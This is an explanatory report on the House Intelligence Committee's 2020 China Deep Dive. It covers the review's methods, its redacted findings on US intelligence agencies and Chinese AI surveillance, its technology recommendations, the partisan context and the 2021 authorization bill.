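# The House Intelligence Committee's 2020 China Deep Dive report

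## What is the China Deep Dive, and how was it made?

*The China Deep Dive* is a House Intelligence Committee report on how well US intelligence agencies understand China. The committee, which oversees those agencies for the House of Representatives, released a redacted 37-page summary on 30 September 2020. The full report is more than 200 pages long, and the committee kept the rest of it classified. The report's central finding is that the agencies have "not sufficiently adapted" to a rising China and to non-military dangers such as pandemics and climate change, and that without a large shift of resources the United States will be unable to keep competing with China.

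### The committee, the agencies and the force of a report

The House created its Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (HPSCI) in 1977. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, Congress had mostly trusted the agencies to regulate themselves, but changed its mind after the press exposed CIA surveillance of Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The committee drafts the House version of the Intelligence Authorization Act, the yearly law that authorizes intelligence spending. It shares some of its jurisdiction with other committees, including those for the armed services, the judiciary and appropriations. Since the authorization act for 1981, the law has also required the agencies to keep the two intelligence committees of Congress "fully and currently informed" and to hand over what the committees request for oversight. That duty largely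 explains how congressional staff could read thousands of secret assessments.

"Intelligence community" is the name for the agencies and offices that do this work. There were 17 of them in 2020, and the Space Force has since become the eighteenth. The CIA is not part of any department, but eight of the 17 were in the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. Others belonged to the departments of State, Treasury, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security. Above them is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress created after the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 proposed it in 2004. According to ODNI's *What We Do*, the director heads the community, oversees the main intelligence budget and advises the president. Most of the agencies also answer to a cabinet secretary, so a recommendation to "the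 intelligence community" goes to many agencies with different bosses.

A committee report does not bind agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Bills* explains that language in the reports accompanying spending bills generally has no statutory force, but agencies take it seriously because they must return every year to justify their budgets. The deep dive was even further removed from law because it did not accompany a bill.

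The deep dive's proposals could become binding only through legislation. *House Report 116-565* (2020), the House Intelligence Committee's report on the 2021 authorization bill, gives an idea of how that works. Most of the committee's instructions to the agencies are in a classified annex to the bill, and the committee wrote that the executive branch "shall strictly comply" with them. However, the bill incorporates only one part of that material, a classified schedule of authorized spending. A recommendation becomes an obligation if it is included in the bill's text or that schedule and the bill becomes law. Otherwise it remains advice, though agencies face some budgetary pressure to follow it.

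### Why the committee looked, and when

The committee gave two reasons for the review. The first was that the agencies' ability to answer questions about major rival states had atrophied during the long focus on counterterrorism and the Middle East. According to the committee, the decline began after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the agencies lost budget, staff and morale. The money came back after 2001, but it went to the fight against al Qaeda and its offshoots, and the agencies treated their traditional missions as secondary. Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who chaired the committee, called the counterterrorism mission very largely successful in The World's interview *Schiff* (2020), published on the day of the release. He described the loss of skill against "hard targets", meaning states that are difficult to spy on, as the trade-off.

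The second reason was China itself, which the committee called a "unique and growing strategic challenge". Western governments had admitted China to the World Trade Organization partly because they expected it to become freer as it grew richer. The committee judged that this expectation had been badly wrong, and that American leaders now needed to understand Beijing's intentions much better.

The committee's first reason for starting the review was that the agencies had atrophied, and its main finding was that they had not adapted. A review can confirm a suspicion, but these two claims are close enough that a reader would want to see the evidence, and nearly all of it is secret.

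Accounts of the review's length differ. The committee's announcement, reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, called it a "two year-long review". CNN repeated the figure in *US intelligence agencies have 'not sufficiently adapted' to counter China*, a story on the site of the North Carolina broadcaster WRAL, and Schiff used it in October 2020 in *Chairman Schiff Speech at the Brookings Institution*. But the public summary says the review began in May 2019, which would make it about 16 months long. Schiff announced the "formal launch" of the deep dive at a hearing on 16 May 2019, according to the transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *China's Digital Authoritarianism* (2019), which supports the later start date.

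The House Intelligence Committee's *FACT SHEET* on the report explains part of the gap. It says Schiff ordered the review at the start of the 116th Congress, which opened in January 2019, so by this count the work took about 21 months. Sixteen months is the better figure for the review itself, and "two years" loosely describes the Congress in which it took place. The committee also had earlier work to build on. At the launch hearing, Devin Nunes, its senior Republican, cited a 2012 report on the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE and a 2018 report on China's "malign activities" and the agencies' response to them.

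House Report 116-565, printed on 30 October 2020, says that the committee intends to issue its China report before the Congress ends. The public summary had already been out for a month, so the passage is most likely left over from an earlier draft rather than evidence of a second report.

### How COVID-19 entered the text

Schiff's opening statement at the launch hearing covered surveillance, artificial intelligence as a means of social control, and Chinese influence abroad, but not disease. Seven months into the review, hospitals in Wuhan began to see clusters of an unknown pneumonia. In the September 2020 summary, three of the eight subsections about China have COVID-19 in their headings, and the central finding includes global health.

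The pandemic also gave the committee a new reason to want the agencies to follow provincial politics more closely and to warn of outbreaks as well as military moves. Most Americans had never heard of Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people with direct flights to New York and San Francisco. The committee thought local officials there had reason to fear punishment from above and so plausibly failed to act in time. Analysts who watch only the leadership in Beijing would miss events of this kind. The deep dive does not judge how well the agencies warned of COVID-19 itself, which the committee left to a separate review.

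The footnotes on the agencies' working methods cite web pages with the date 3 January 2020, while those on China have dates as late as 10 July. Staff probably settled the report's structure before the pandemic and added the material on the disease later, though no earlier draft is public to confirm this.

### How staff carried out the review

Committee staff from both parties interviewed intelligence officers for hundreds of hours, read thousands of analytic assessments and visited sites at more than a dozen intelligence agencies. They also asked users of intelligence (the agencies call them "customers") in several government departments how well it served them. According to the committee's fact sheet, each agency could then comment on the classified chapter about its own performance. The staff aimed to judge how the agencies perform at each stage of their work on China, recommend improvements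 to both raw reports and finished analysis, and decide whether current resources are adequate.

For the first of these aims, the committee used the agencies' own description of their work, a six-step cycle set out on the U.S. Intelligence Community's official web page *How The IC Works*. The committee asked several questions about each step, and the table gives one per step.

| Step | What happens | A question the committee asked |
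|---|---|---|
| Planning | Policymakers, from the president down, decide what they need to know. | How do decision-makers convey their needs on China to the agencies? |
| Collection | Agencies gather raw information from human sources, intercepted signals, satellites and public material. | Does the collection strategy meet defined needs in good time? |
| Processing | Specialists decode, translate and sort what comes in. | Are the agencies' techniques at least as good as comparable commercial ones? |
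| Analysis | Analysts combine the sources into finished assessments. | Can analysts answer customers before the decision has to be made? |
| Dissemination | Agencies deliver the assessments to officials, for example in the President's Daily Brief. | Do customers have the computer equipment they need to read them? |
| Evaluation | Customers respond, and their responses shape the next round of planning. | How do analysts and briefers pass feedback to the people who collect? |

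This scheme has the advantage of covering the whole path from a policymaker's question to the answer. A review of collection alone would miss problems further along, such as a trade negotiator who lacks the clearance or the terminal to read the intelligence. The scheme's weakness is that it makes intelligence work look too orderly. Older versions had five steps in a straight line, and critics objected that the real work is far messier. In 2011 the Director of National Intelligence added evaluation, which goes on throughout the process. The committee also had some trouble fitting its findings into the scheme. The "Evaluation" section of the public summary, where readers would expect findings about feedback, has one about Chinese influence operations in the United States and another about Chinese hackers.

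Outsiders have limited means of checking the work. The committee did not publish a score for any agency or any step of the intelligence cycle. It did not explain how staff chose the assessments they read, and a few thousand documents picked for convenience could give a different picture from a random sample of the same size. The public text contains no case study, such as a comparison of a particular decision in Beijing with what analysts had predicted. "Hundreds of hours" is also less than it sounds, since 500 hours divided equally among 17 agencies would be about 30 hours each. The findings include no budget figure or staff count, although the adequacy of resources was one of the three things under review.

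None of the summary's 87 footnotes is attached to a finding or a recommendation. Most support the chapter on China and cite newspapers, think tanks and public government documents. The launch hearing is one of the few pieces of the committee's own evidence that a reader can trace to the summary. Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute testified there that the Chinese Communist Party uses technology to expand its power, and the committee cited her. The footnotes don't mention Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, who told the same hearing that the spread of Chinese surveillance equipment is different from a deliberate effort to remake other governments in China's image. The classified chapters may treat such disagreements more fully.

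### What the document contains, and what is missing

The full report consists of the public summary and a set of classified chapters, each on one agency. After an introduction, some 16 of the summary's 37 pages describe China, three explain the intelligence cycle, and the last 11 contain the findings and recommendations, mostly in the order of the cycle. Unlike the classified chapters, the public findings cover the intelligence community as a whole, so readers can rarely tell which agency did well or badly.

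The report has 23 public findings, seven on the intelligence community in general and 16 on its China work. It also has 36 public recommendations, four general and 32 on China. Over 100 more recommendations are classified, so the public has seen at most roughly a quarter of all the recommendations. The numbering restarts at one in each group, so a citation of "finding 4" could refer to either of two findings.

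Even the public findings are partly redacted. At least 13 of the 23 are missing words, and only the number, 16, is left of the last one. Some others are missing the words that gave the judgement. The first finding on China reads, "There is [blank] familiarity and expertise on China issues". Either "insufficient" or "growing" would fit the gap. Schiff's remark to The World that "we don't have the personnel, the language skills, the expertise" makes a negative word much more likely, but it doesn't show how serious the shortage was or where in the intelligence community it lay.

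The fact sheet sometimes doesn't show where the summary was redacted. For example, it says the agencies are struggling to adapt to the "increasing availability and commodification of data" and ends the sentence there. In the summary, the sentence continues with a comma and a redaction.

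## What does the report say about the agencies, China's technology and AI?

The committee's main complaint, clear despite the redactions, is that the agencies had organised themselves around counterterrorism and the military's needs, while China had also become a problem for trade negotiators, health officials and research funders. The report mentions artificial intelligence in a background chapter on China, in a finding about the agencies' own tools, and in a recommendation that the agencies share such tools. None of these passages assesses how well the agencies followed Chinese AI.

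### What the committee found wrong with the agencies

The report's broadest finding is that the agencies should realign their resources, and a few recommendations show how. The House Intelligence Committee asked the agencies to find systems that run on counterterrorism money but serve other missions, and to fund them from the right accounts. Otherwise, a cut to counterterrorism funding could accidentally end a China programme that depends on it. The committee also suggested retraining counterterrorism officers for other work.

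The committee found that the agencies put too little emphasis on "soft" threats, meaning long-term dangers such as pandemics and climate change, and on the harm these do to the American economy. It wanted a set of warning signs for disease outbreaks and severe environmental damage, modeled on the "indications and warnings" that military intelligence analysts watch for, such as troop movements that suggest an attack is coming.

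The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 was meant to make the agencies work together, but the committee also found that they had not fully done so outside counterterrorism. This matters for China because Chinese activity crosses the regions into which agencies divide their work. For example, an officer who covers Africa may be the first to notice a Chinese port deal there. In his Brookings speech, Schiff said he wanted every intelligence employee, including those working on Africa or Latin America, to have a grounding in "China 101".

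The agencies were also struggling with the growing amount of available data, much of it for sale. Social media and mobile phones sped up events, which made it harder for the agencies to answer officials' questions in time for their decisions.

The committee wanted more analysis for the departments of State, Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, for health agencies, and for domestic agencies that had rarely used intelligence. It thought that working out in detail what these departments and agencies need would help with trade negotiations, visa decisions and future outbreaks. MITRE's *Meeting the China Challenge* (2023) makes the same complaint, describing intelligence agencies as still focused on threats to military assets, borders and partners. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, quotes Schiff in support, so its paper is not fully independent confirmation.

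The last major complaint is about secrecy. Agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own list of permitted readers. Two officials with the same clearance can see different evidence about the same Chinese decision, and the committee found that this limits their common understanding of what China intends. But compartments also limit what any one person can give away, and in 2019 alone, American courts sent three former intelligence officers to prison for passing secrets to China or trying to. The committee did not settle this conflict, but asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, to use the lowest appropriate classification without sacrificing sensitive analysis to reach more readers.

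### China's AI

In the background chapter, the committee wrote that US leadership in artificial intelligence and quantum computing is "no longer assured". The sentence has no footnote, and the chapter does not compare American and Chinese models, chips or researchers. The closest it comes to measuring this is a figure from *Wired* magazine that more than a dozen Chinese AI companies were worth over a billion dollars each. The committee thought Chinese technology firms had started out with illicitly acquired foreign technology and billions of dollars in state subsidies, and could now compete successfully abroad.

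Most of the report's AI material is about surveillance, which the committee called "digital authoritarianism". China had installed hundreds of millions of cameras, many with facial recognition. In Xinjiang, the authorities had interned over a million Muslims and used predictive algorithms to choose people to detain. During the pandemic, a phone app called Alipay Health Code gave users a green, yellow or red code for their quarantine status and sent their data to the local police. Chinese companies were selling AI surveillance products to over 60 countries, according to a Carnegie Endowment study that the committee cited.

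That last number counts the countries that buy the systems, so it gives little indication of how well the systems work or how the buyers use them. The committee's one detailed case is also weak evidence about AI. Ecuador adopted Chinese surveillance technology in 2011, and its domestic intelligence service used it to follow dissidents, but the committee did not explain what part AI played, if any.

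The chapter's sources on AI are all public, so they show what outsiders knew about Chinese AI by 2020, but not what the agencies knew.

In 2026 the United States still led China in AI, but by a matter of months. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. Stanford University's AI Index, using a different measure, had judged in April that the gap "has effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported.

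### The agencies' own AI

The sixth general finding is about the tools that American agencies use. The committee wrote that AI, machine learning and other advanced analytic techniques will be "integral enablers" of US national security, and that failing to modernize carries a high strategic risk. Such tools might transcribe intercepted calls, translate documents or pick out missile launchers in satellite images.

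The finding is a forecast that does not mention China. The committee did not say how much the agencies used AI in 2020 or which of them were behind. This finding is easy to confuse with the chapter on Chinese AI. The Hill's *House panel says US intelligence community not equipped* opens with a warning that the agencies could not handle evolving Chinese threats "in the fields of technology and politics", and mentions the risk of neglecting AI a few paragraphs later. A reader could easily conclude that the committee had found the agencies were neglecting Chinese AI.

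**The committee did not say in any of its unredacted findings that the agencies had failed to track Chinese AI.** Several findings do imply that they might have. Researchers publish much of their AI work, so an agency that handles large amounts of data badly would probably miss some of it. The committee also expected open-source intelligence, which draws on public material, to become "increasingly indispensable" to analysis. It wanted the agencies to hire more technologists and to give more support to the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. According to Brunnstrom, Schiff made the broader charge in an interview with Reuters that the agencies had been slow to turn to China "across practically every domain", which would presumably include technology.

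A verdict on Chinese AI could also be behind a redaction. The tenth China finding begins "The U.S. government must prioritize developing", and the rest is redacted. The third says that the range of subjects involved in China work requires a workforce with some redacted quality, plausibly technical skill. In the seventh, the words before a judgement on open sources are missing, and the sixteenth is blank. Other redactions seem less likely to concern AI. The sixth says that something redacted "challenge[s]" the agencies' ability to do something, also redacted. Since this finding is about collection, it could refer to Chinese cameras that make it harder for spies to meet their sources. The eighth concerns transnational issues outside the usual definition of national security, so disease or climate is a better guess than AI.

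Outside evidence makes a gap in the agencies' coverage of Chinese technology plausible. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argued in a brief on open-source intelligence that American monitoring of foreign science favoured military matters over emerging technologies. It also said the agencies treated public material as an aid to secret sources and gave it a low priority for funding. By its count, China had more than 60,000 people collecting and analysing foreign science from open sources, while the United States had no equivalent organisation. But CSET was arguing for a new national centre, and its brief does not show that the agencies missed any particular Chinese advance.

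### The recommendations on technology

One of the four general recommendations in the public report is about AI. The committee asked ODNI to identify uses of AI that several agencies share, then use its coordination and budget powers to pool spending, expertise and data around them. This doesn't seem to have been a priority, since the committee's fact sheet included the other three general recommendations but not this one.

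The committee wanted an outside body to review who is in charge of open-source intelligence and to propose a simpler and stronger arrangement. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which became the Open Source Center, had long done this work for the government. But Cheng (2020), in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, a Heritage Foundation report from the month before the committee's summary, complained that the center's material was now available only on government-approved computers. As a result, Cheng wrote, there was no single good source of public information about China. Schiff was concerned about the volume of what he called "digital dust" from inside China. Analysts have read Chinese official statements closely for decades, but the agencies now first need to find the few useful items in a far larger mass of material.

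In its strongest language, the committee said the executive branch "must" carry out a zero-based review of all intelligence programmes. In such a review, officials have to justify the whole cost of each programme, not just the change from last year's budget, so an old counterterrorism system could lose its funding even if nobody had complained about it. The drawback is the work involved, because every manager has to write a defence, even for programmes that plainly should continue. The people who would conduct the review also belong to the same executive branch that built the budget.

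One of the report's recommendations on China is that the agencies hire more technologists, economists and health professionals as analysts, and let them specialise narrowly without losing their chance of promotion. Large organisations usually promote people who move between jobs or into management, which puts specialists at a disadvantage. Another recommendation is that the agencies share data better with non-defence departments to help screen foreign investment in American companies, apply sanctions and find risky suppliers. All three are relevant to AI. For instance, a Chinese fund might buy into an American AI start-up, or a firm under sanctions might buy chips through a subsidiary.

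The most ambitious proposal is a study group of members from both parties and both chambers of Congress. It would examine the agencies' organisation and legal powers, with the aim of reforming the National Security Act of 1947 and the 2004 act. The proposal responds to the finding on poor integration. It could also affect AI, since the law determines how far ODNI can make agencies pool their money. The committee did not say which provisions it wanted to change.

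### An example: tracking a Chinese AI firm

Suppose the Commerce Department asks an intelligence analyst whether a Chinese AI firm has caught up with its American rivals and who supplies its chips. The table lists what the analyst would need alongside the committee's matching public recommendations.

| What the analyst needs | Recommendation that would help |
|---|---|
| A precise question from the Commerce Department, and a reply on whether the answer was useful | More support for non-traditional customers, and better ways for them to give feedback |
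| The firm's research papers, company filings and job advertisements, mostly in Chinese | Better use of public information, and the outside review of open-source intelligence |
| Software to translate and sort this material | Shared AI tools across the agencies |
| A colleague who can judge the firm's technical claims | Specialist careers for technologists |
| Records of the firm's investors, suppliers and customers | Data-sharing for investment screening, sanctions and supply chains |
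| A version of the answer that Commerce officials have clearance to read | Assessments at the lowest appropriate classification |

Schiff called this skill "layered expertise", meaning the ability to understand a technical question and relate it to Chinese politics. In this case, an analyst would need to know both what a benchmark score means and what a Communist Party committee does inside a private company.

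Nothing in the public list provides for testing the firm's product, though testing can change the answer considerably. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in 2026, its own figures suggested that the model was about as capable as American models from two months earlier. CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, some of them not public, that it had chosen before seeing the results. It found that the model performed about as well as an American model from eight months earlier. An analyst relying only on DeepSeek's report would have told the Commerce Department that the gap was a quarter of what CAISI measured.

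CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which the committee saw in 2020 as a customer that needed more help from the intelligence agencies. On this question, the department could do the technical work itself, but it would still need the agencies to find out what a test can't reveal, such as a hidden investor or the firm's plans.

### Would pooling AI spending work?

Many agencies need software that translates Mandarin or recognises objects in photographs. If each buys its own, the government pays several times for much the same thing. Pooling resources could also help because engineers with security clearances are scarce and machine learning usually improves with more data. The committee's proposal was fairly modest, since ODNI would pool resources only for uses the agencies share.

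But sharing tools and data among agencies has risks. An agency that intercepts phone calls has very different data from one that studies satellite images, so a tool built for both may not work well for either. A flaw in a shared model would mislead every agency at once, whereas separate models give analysts results to compare. Pooled data is also a more valuable target for spies. The committee mentioned the 2014 theft of federal personnel and background-check records, which investigators attributed to Chinese state hackers. And the more people who can search the shared data, the less compartments protect the secrets in it.

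The committee published no estimate of how much AI work the agencies duplicate, so outsiders can't tell whether the savings would justify these risks. A sensible compromise would be to share the basics, such as computing power and translation, and leave specialised tools to each agency. The committee also recommended moving successful experiments from start-up money to regular funding as soon as practical, which would protect good tools that a single agency had developed.

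Pooling would improve the agencies' use of AI, but it would not by itself tell them much about China's AI. CSET proposed a National S&T Analysis Center for that purpose. It would be an independent body, like the National Science Foundation, and would work from open sources. CSET wanted it outside the intelligence community because the laws governing the agencies make it hard for them to share information with companies, universities and local governments. The centre could warn a university about a suspicious research partnership more easily than the CIA could. But it would lack the agencies' secret sources and add another organisation to coordinate in a system the committee already found poorly integrated.

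### Do soft threats compete with China for money?

Schiff acknowledged at Brookings that his priorities would require the agencies to "step back from other missions and legacy programs" and accept more risk elsewhere, but he did not name a programme to cut.

Some spending would serve both purposes. An analyst who follows politics in Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, might notice signs of an outbreak as well as a quarrel between officials, and economists can help analyze both tariffs and pandemics. But the overlap is limited. The next pandemic may start outside China, so a warning system has to cover the whole world, and an expert on viruses can't do much to improve estimates of Chinese missile production.

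The hardest choices may be within the China mission. Schiff wanted the agencies to focus on non-traditional competition and not to spend most of their resources on war, "a kinetic conflict that we hope never comes". Yet the committee's chapter on the Chinese military describes missiles that could hit American aircraft carriers and bombers that could threaten Guam. A war over Taiwan may be unlikely in any given year but would be catastrophic, and much the same argument supports watching for pandemics. The zero-based review would have to weigh these dangers against each other. The committee told the reviewers to consider both soft threats and competition with China, but did not say which should come first.

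## Was it a partisan report?

Democrats ran the review and published the report, but staff from both parties did the research, and no Republican on the committee appears to have publicly criticized the result, so "committee report" is the safest label. The parties did fight openly in 2020 over an intelligence bill that included some of the review's proposals, but China was a small part of that dispute.

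### The labels and the voice vote

From the first day, news outlets described the report's political backing differently. Brunnstrom, writing for Reuters, described it as "released by Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee". Sewell's *U.S. Intelligence Community Ill-Prepared to Respond to China, Bipartisan House Report Finds* (2020), published on the national security site Lawfare, followed the committee's own statement that staff had worked "on a bipartisan basis". The Washington Examiner's *House intelligence panel report* (2020) used "Democratic-led", which describes the committee but doesn't indicate who supported the report.

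The committee's phrase is narrower than Sewell's headline. In the public summary, the committee applies it to the staff's interviews, reading and site visits. The committee did not say that Republican staff helped write the findings or that Republican members agreed with them.

Committee members approved the report "by voice vote", according to the committee's announcement as reprinted by beSpacific. In a voice vote, members call out "aye" or "no" together and the chair decides which side has won. Nobody records names or numbers, so everyone may have agreed, or the larger party may have outvoted the smaller one.

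A voice vote can hide disagreement between the parties, as the committee's meeting of 31 July 2020 on its intelligence bill shows. Nunes offered three amendments to the secret part of the bill. The committee decided all three by voice vote, passing one and rejecting the other two despite Republican support. It took a recorded vote on another Nunes amendment, to the public text, and the members present split entirely along party lines.

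Republicans also attached a long written dissent to that bill. The public summary of the China report contains no dissent, which is modest evidence that Republicans found the report acceptable. The classified chapters might include objections, but nobody has mentioned any.

Neither Nunes nor any other committee Republican seems to have made a public statement about the report. Two days after its release, Nunes (2020) mocked the majority in *Opening Statement for Hearing with Joseph B. Maher*, welcoming the audience to the "Trump Impeachment Committee, formerly known as the House Intelligence Committee". The following June, in *Statement of Congressman Devin Nunes*, Nunes (2021) told another House panel that the committee's Republicans had been investigating China's "malign activities" for nearly a decade. He listed Huawei, the Belt and Road programme, stolen intellectual property and the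 South China Sea, all of which the deep dive also covers. Republicans may have kept quiet because they agreed with the report, or because they did not want to give Schiff credit five weeks before an election.

The public text contains little campaign material. The body of the summary names only one American president, Barack Obama, in a passage about assurances from Xi Jinping that China did not keep. Trump's name appears only in a footnote, in the title of a magazine article. *House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2020), a post on the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer's blog, said that the report "aligns quite nicely" with Trump's national security strategy, even though Schiff was a critic of the administration.

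### Impeachment and the boycott

By 2020, the two parties on the committee were barely cooperating in public. The committee had been central to the investigation that led the House to impeach Trump in December 2019, and Schiff was the lead prosecutor at the Senate trial, which ended in acquittal on 5 February 2020.

A week later, the committee's Republicans boycotted a public hearing of its Subcommittee on Strategic Technologies and Advanced Research (STAR). According to *Republicans boycott House intelligence hearing to protest 'inadequate oversight' of spy agencies* (Halaschak, 2020), all nine had signed a letter to Schiff complaining that he had not scheduled a hearing on the failures that the Justice Department's inspector general had found in the FBI's investigation of the 2016 Trump campaign. They added that plenty of other committees could hold public hearings on new technology.

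Jim Himes, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, called this explanation "as wrongheaded as it is mendacious". He said Chris Stewart of Utah, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had given a different reason a week earlier: Nunes wanted Republicans to stay out of the committee's public work because of a grievance over impeachment. Himes said the real reason was a feud over Nunes's phone records, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Republicans scold Schiff, skip panel's hearing* (2020). In the impeachment trial, Schiff had used records that showed Nunes in contact with Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani and Giuliani's associate Lev Parnas.

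The hearing was about how the agencies could make better use of AI and other new technology, a subject the deep dive's findings also cover. One witness was Nick Sinai, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States who was then advising an investment firm. In *Prepared Statement by Nick Sinai*, he told the subcommittee that software start-ups usually enter the intelligence market last, so the agencies see new products years late. A company needed 18 to 36 months on average to go from an introduction to a first sale. Sinai's firm invested in such companies, so he had an interest in faster purchasing, but slow purchasing would help explain why the committee worried about a "failure to modernize".

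The boycott is weak evidence that Republicans opposed the China review. In their letter, they asked for less publicity and more work in "the Committee's classified spaces". The review involved that kind of work, such as reading secret assessments and interviewing intelligence officers.

### Ratcliffe's welcome and the election

John Ratcliffe of Texas, one of the nine who signed the letter, became Director of National Intelligence in May 2020. He had sat on the committee for the first year of the review, and by September he was in charge of the agencies the review criticised.

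Ratcliffe, the new director of national intelligence, welcomed the report as support for his own view of China, although it criticised the agencies he oversaw. He told the Washington Examiner he was glad to see Congress recognise "what I've been saying since my confirmation", that China was a greater threat to US national security than any other nation. He promised to commit the resources needed to understand that threat, but did not name any programme that would grow or shrink. He neither accepted nor disputed the finding that the agencies had failed to adapt.

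The report also touched on an argument about the coming election. In August, William Evanina, the government's senior counterintelligence official, had written in a public assessment of foreign interference that China preferred that Trump lose and was expanding its efforts to influence American policy, while Russia was using "a range of measures" to denigrate Joe Biden. Attorney General William Barr then said that China was the more assertive of the two. Schiff called this "flat-out false", saying that Russia was actively interfering while China merely "had a preference". He accused officials of misleading the public by describing China as the bigger threat "in global terms".

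Ratcliffe responded to the deep dive in exactly those terms. Schiff's committee had given the administration a useful quotation without conceding the argument, since China can be the greater long-term rival even if Russia does more to interfere in a particular election.

### The Republicans' own China report

On the day the committee released its summary, House Republicans published a much broader plan. It came from a China Task Force that their leader, Kevin McCarthy, had set up under Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the Foreign Affairs Committee. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Democrats refused to join the task force, which was meant to be bipartisan. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ICYMI*, a press release on the launch, counted over 400 recommendations and meetings with more than 130 leaders. Stewart sat on both the task force and the House Intelligence Committee,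 so at least one task force member also had access to the secret review.

The two reports overlap on intelligence and defence. The task force wanted stronger counterintelligence and more Mandarin speakers, according to Brunnstrom. The committee wanted the government to get better at disrupting Chinese influence operations, and one of its partly redacted recommendations is about officers who speak Mandarin. Both called for a larger American effort in the Indo-Pacific, though the committee put diplomacy and trade alongside defence.

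The committee and the task force differed in their other priorities. The task force's proposals included a bigger defence budget, new ground-launched missiles and the modernisation of all US land, sea and air nuclear forces. The committee put much more weight on disease and climate change, and wrote that both "necessitate a degree of cooperation" with China.

The task force and the committee differed only in tone about past policy. The task force concluded that 40 years of diplomatic engagement with China had failed. The committee also thought that Western hopes for a freer China had been badly wrong, but added that this optimism "was not entirely unfounded", because China had introduced village elections.

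They also divided the blame for COVID-19 differently. Nine days before the two China reports came out, McCaul published a separate report on the pandemic. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases Final Report on Origins of COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) called both the Chinese Communist Party and the World Health Organization (WHO) "culpable" in the virus's spread. The Intelligence Committee sharply criticised Beijing for obstructing inquiries into the virus's origin, but did not criticise the WHO.

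### The fight over the 2021 bill

The best record of what the committee's Republicans disliked in 2020 is their dissent on H.R. 7856, the House intelligence authorization bill for 2021. The committee wrote that the bill contained "provisions developed during the Committee's study" of China but did not list them. Eleven Democrats voted for the bill on 31 July, and eight Republicans voted against it.

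The Republicans, in a dissent that Nunes signed, called the authorization bill the committee's first partisan one in a decade. They had tried to strike 39 provisions from the public text and 25 from the classified annex. They accused Democrats of abandoning negotiations, dropping agreed compromises and adding "political poison pills" less than 48 hours before the vote.

Democrats replied that Republicans were really objecting to "a handful" of provisions meant to prevent abuses by Trump or his allies. They argued that Republicans would almost certainly have agreed to the same provisions under any other president.

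The list of provisions partly supports each side. The dissent identifies 33 of the 39, and 12 of these would have restrained presidents or their campaigns. Seven of the 12 dealt with foreign contacts and foreign money in elections, four with inspectors general and whistleblowers, and one with presidential emergency powers. Republicans called several of them "political hit jobs", so Trump was clearly a large part of the dispute. But 12 is more than a handful, and the other 21 include ordinary disagreements, such as whether agencies other than the CIA needed the power to support arts education.

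A few objections did involve China and technology. The table compares them with two related provisions that the dissent does not mention. Section numbers are from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020).

| Provision | What it covered | Republican objection |
|---|---|---|
| 601 | New duties for ODNI's Director of Science and Technology | Too broad, and ODNI had handled similar changes badly |
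| 811–813 | Chinese security services in Hong Kong, a research partnership on China's activities, and Chinese regulation of medicines and protective equipment | Public reports could help adversaries |
| 906 | A joint intelligence estimate on the threat of pandemics | The same |
| 908 | A report on open-source intelligence about science and technology | The same |
| 408 | A permanent Climate Security Advisory Council | The council should keep its expiry date |
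| 608 | Shared AI research across the agencies | None stated |
| 909 | An independent study of open-source intelligence | None stated |

Section 601 was the most important technology provision in dispute. It would have put the Director of Science and Technology in charge of a long-term research strategy for all the agencies and a committee with a representative from each. The committee would have looked for duplicated projects and could have advised on foreign adversaries' scientific advances. Republicans questioned the purpose of the change and thought ODNI's earlier failures were a reason to study such a large reorganisation first. This was a normal dispute about how much power ODNI should have over the agencies, and it had nothing to do with Trump.

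Republicans wrote that they did not necessarily disagree with the topics of the Hong Kong, pandemic and open-source reports, but they worried that if the agencies had to publish what they knew, foreign governments could work out what the agencies did not know. Republicans accepted a continuing duty to report on the climate council's work, but wanted evidence of a gap in climate intelligence before making the council permanent. So the parties disagreed more about climate than about disease, although the deep dive treats the two together as neglected "soft" threats.

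Section 608 is very close to the deep dive's recommendation on AI. It stated that every agency already used AI in some form and that many of the agencies' research efforts overlapped. The Director of National Intelligence would have had 180 days to identify work worth sharing, and another 180 to produce a plan for each project. Republicans promised to support the whole bill if their amendments passed, so they apparently had no serious objection to this section. This is not certain, because the dissent does not identify six of the 39 provisions, and the 25 in the annex are secret.

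The Republicans did not dispute the China review itself either. The report on the bill contains both the review's central finding and the dissent. Nunes went through the bill section by section and did not mention the finding.

After the party-line vote, the House and Senate intelligence committees negotiated a different text, according to the U.S. Congress's explanation of the 2021 act, and that text became law.

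## What did the report change in law, agencies and later oversight?

The deep dive most clearly influenced the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021, in which Congress ordered an outside study of open-source intelligence. The House Intelligence Committee also told the Pentagon to review how many defence analysts worked on China and Russia. A year after the report came out, the CIA created a China Mission Center. This was the kind of change the committee wanted, but the agency attributed it to its own reviews.

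By 2020, leaders of both parties wanted the agencies to pay more attention to China, so a later change that matches one of the report's recommendations is weak evidence of the report's influence. A provision in the committee's own 2021 bill is better evidence. The committee wrote that some of the bill came out of its China study but did not say which parts, and Schiff later identified this provision as one of them.

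### The open-source study

That provision commissioned the outside study to advise on who should run open-source work. Schiff pointed to it at Brookings, where he said the review had shown that better use of open sources would help well beyond the China mission.

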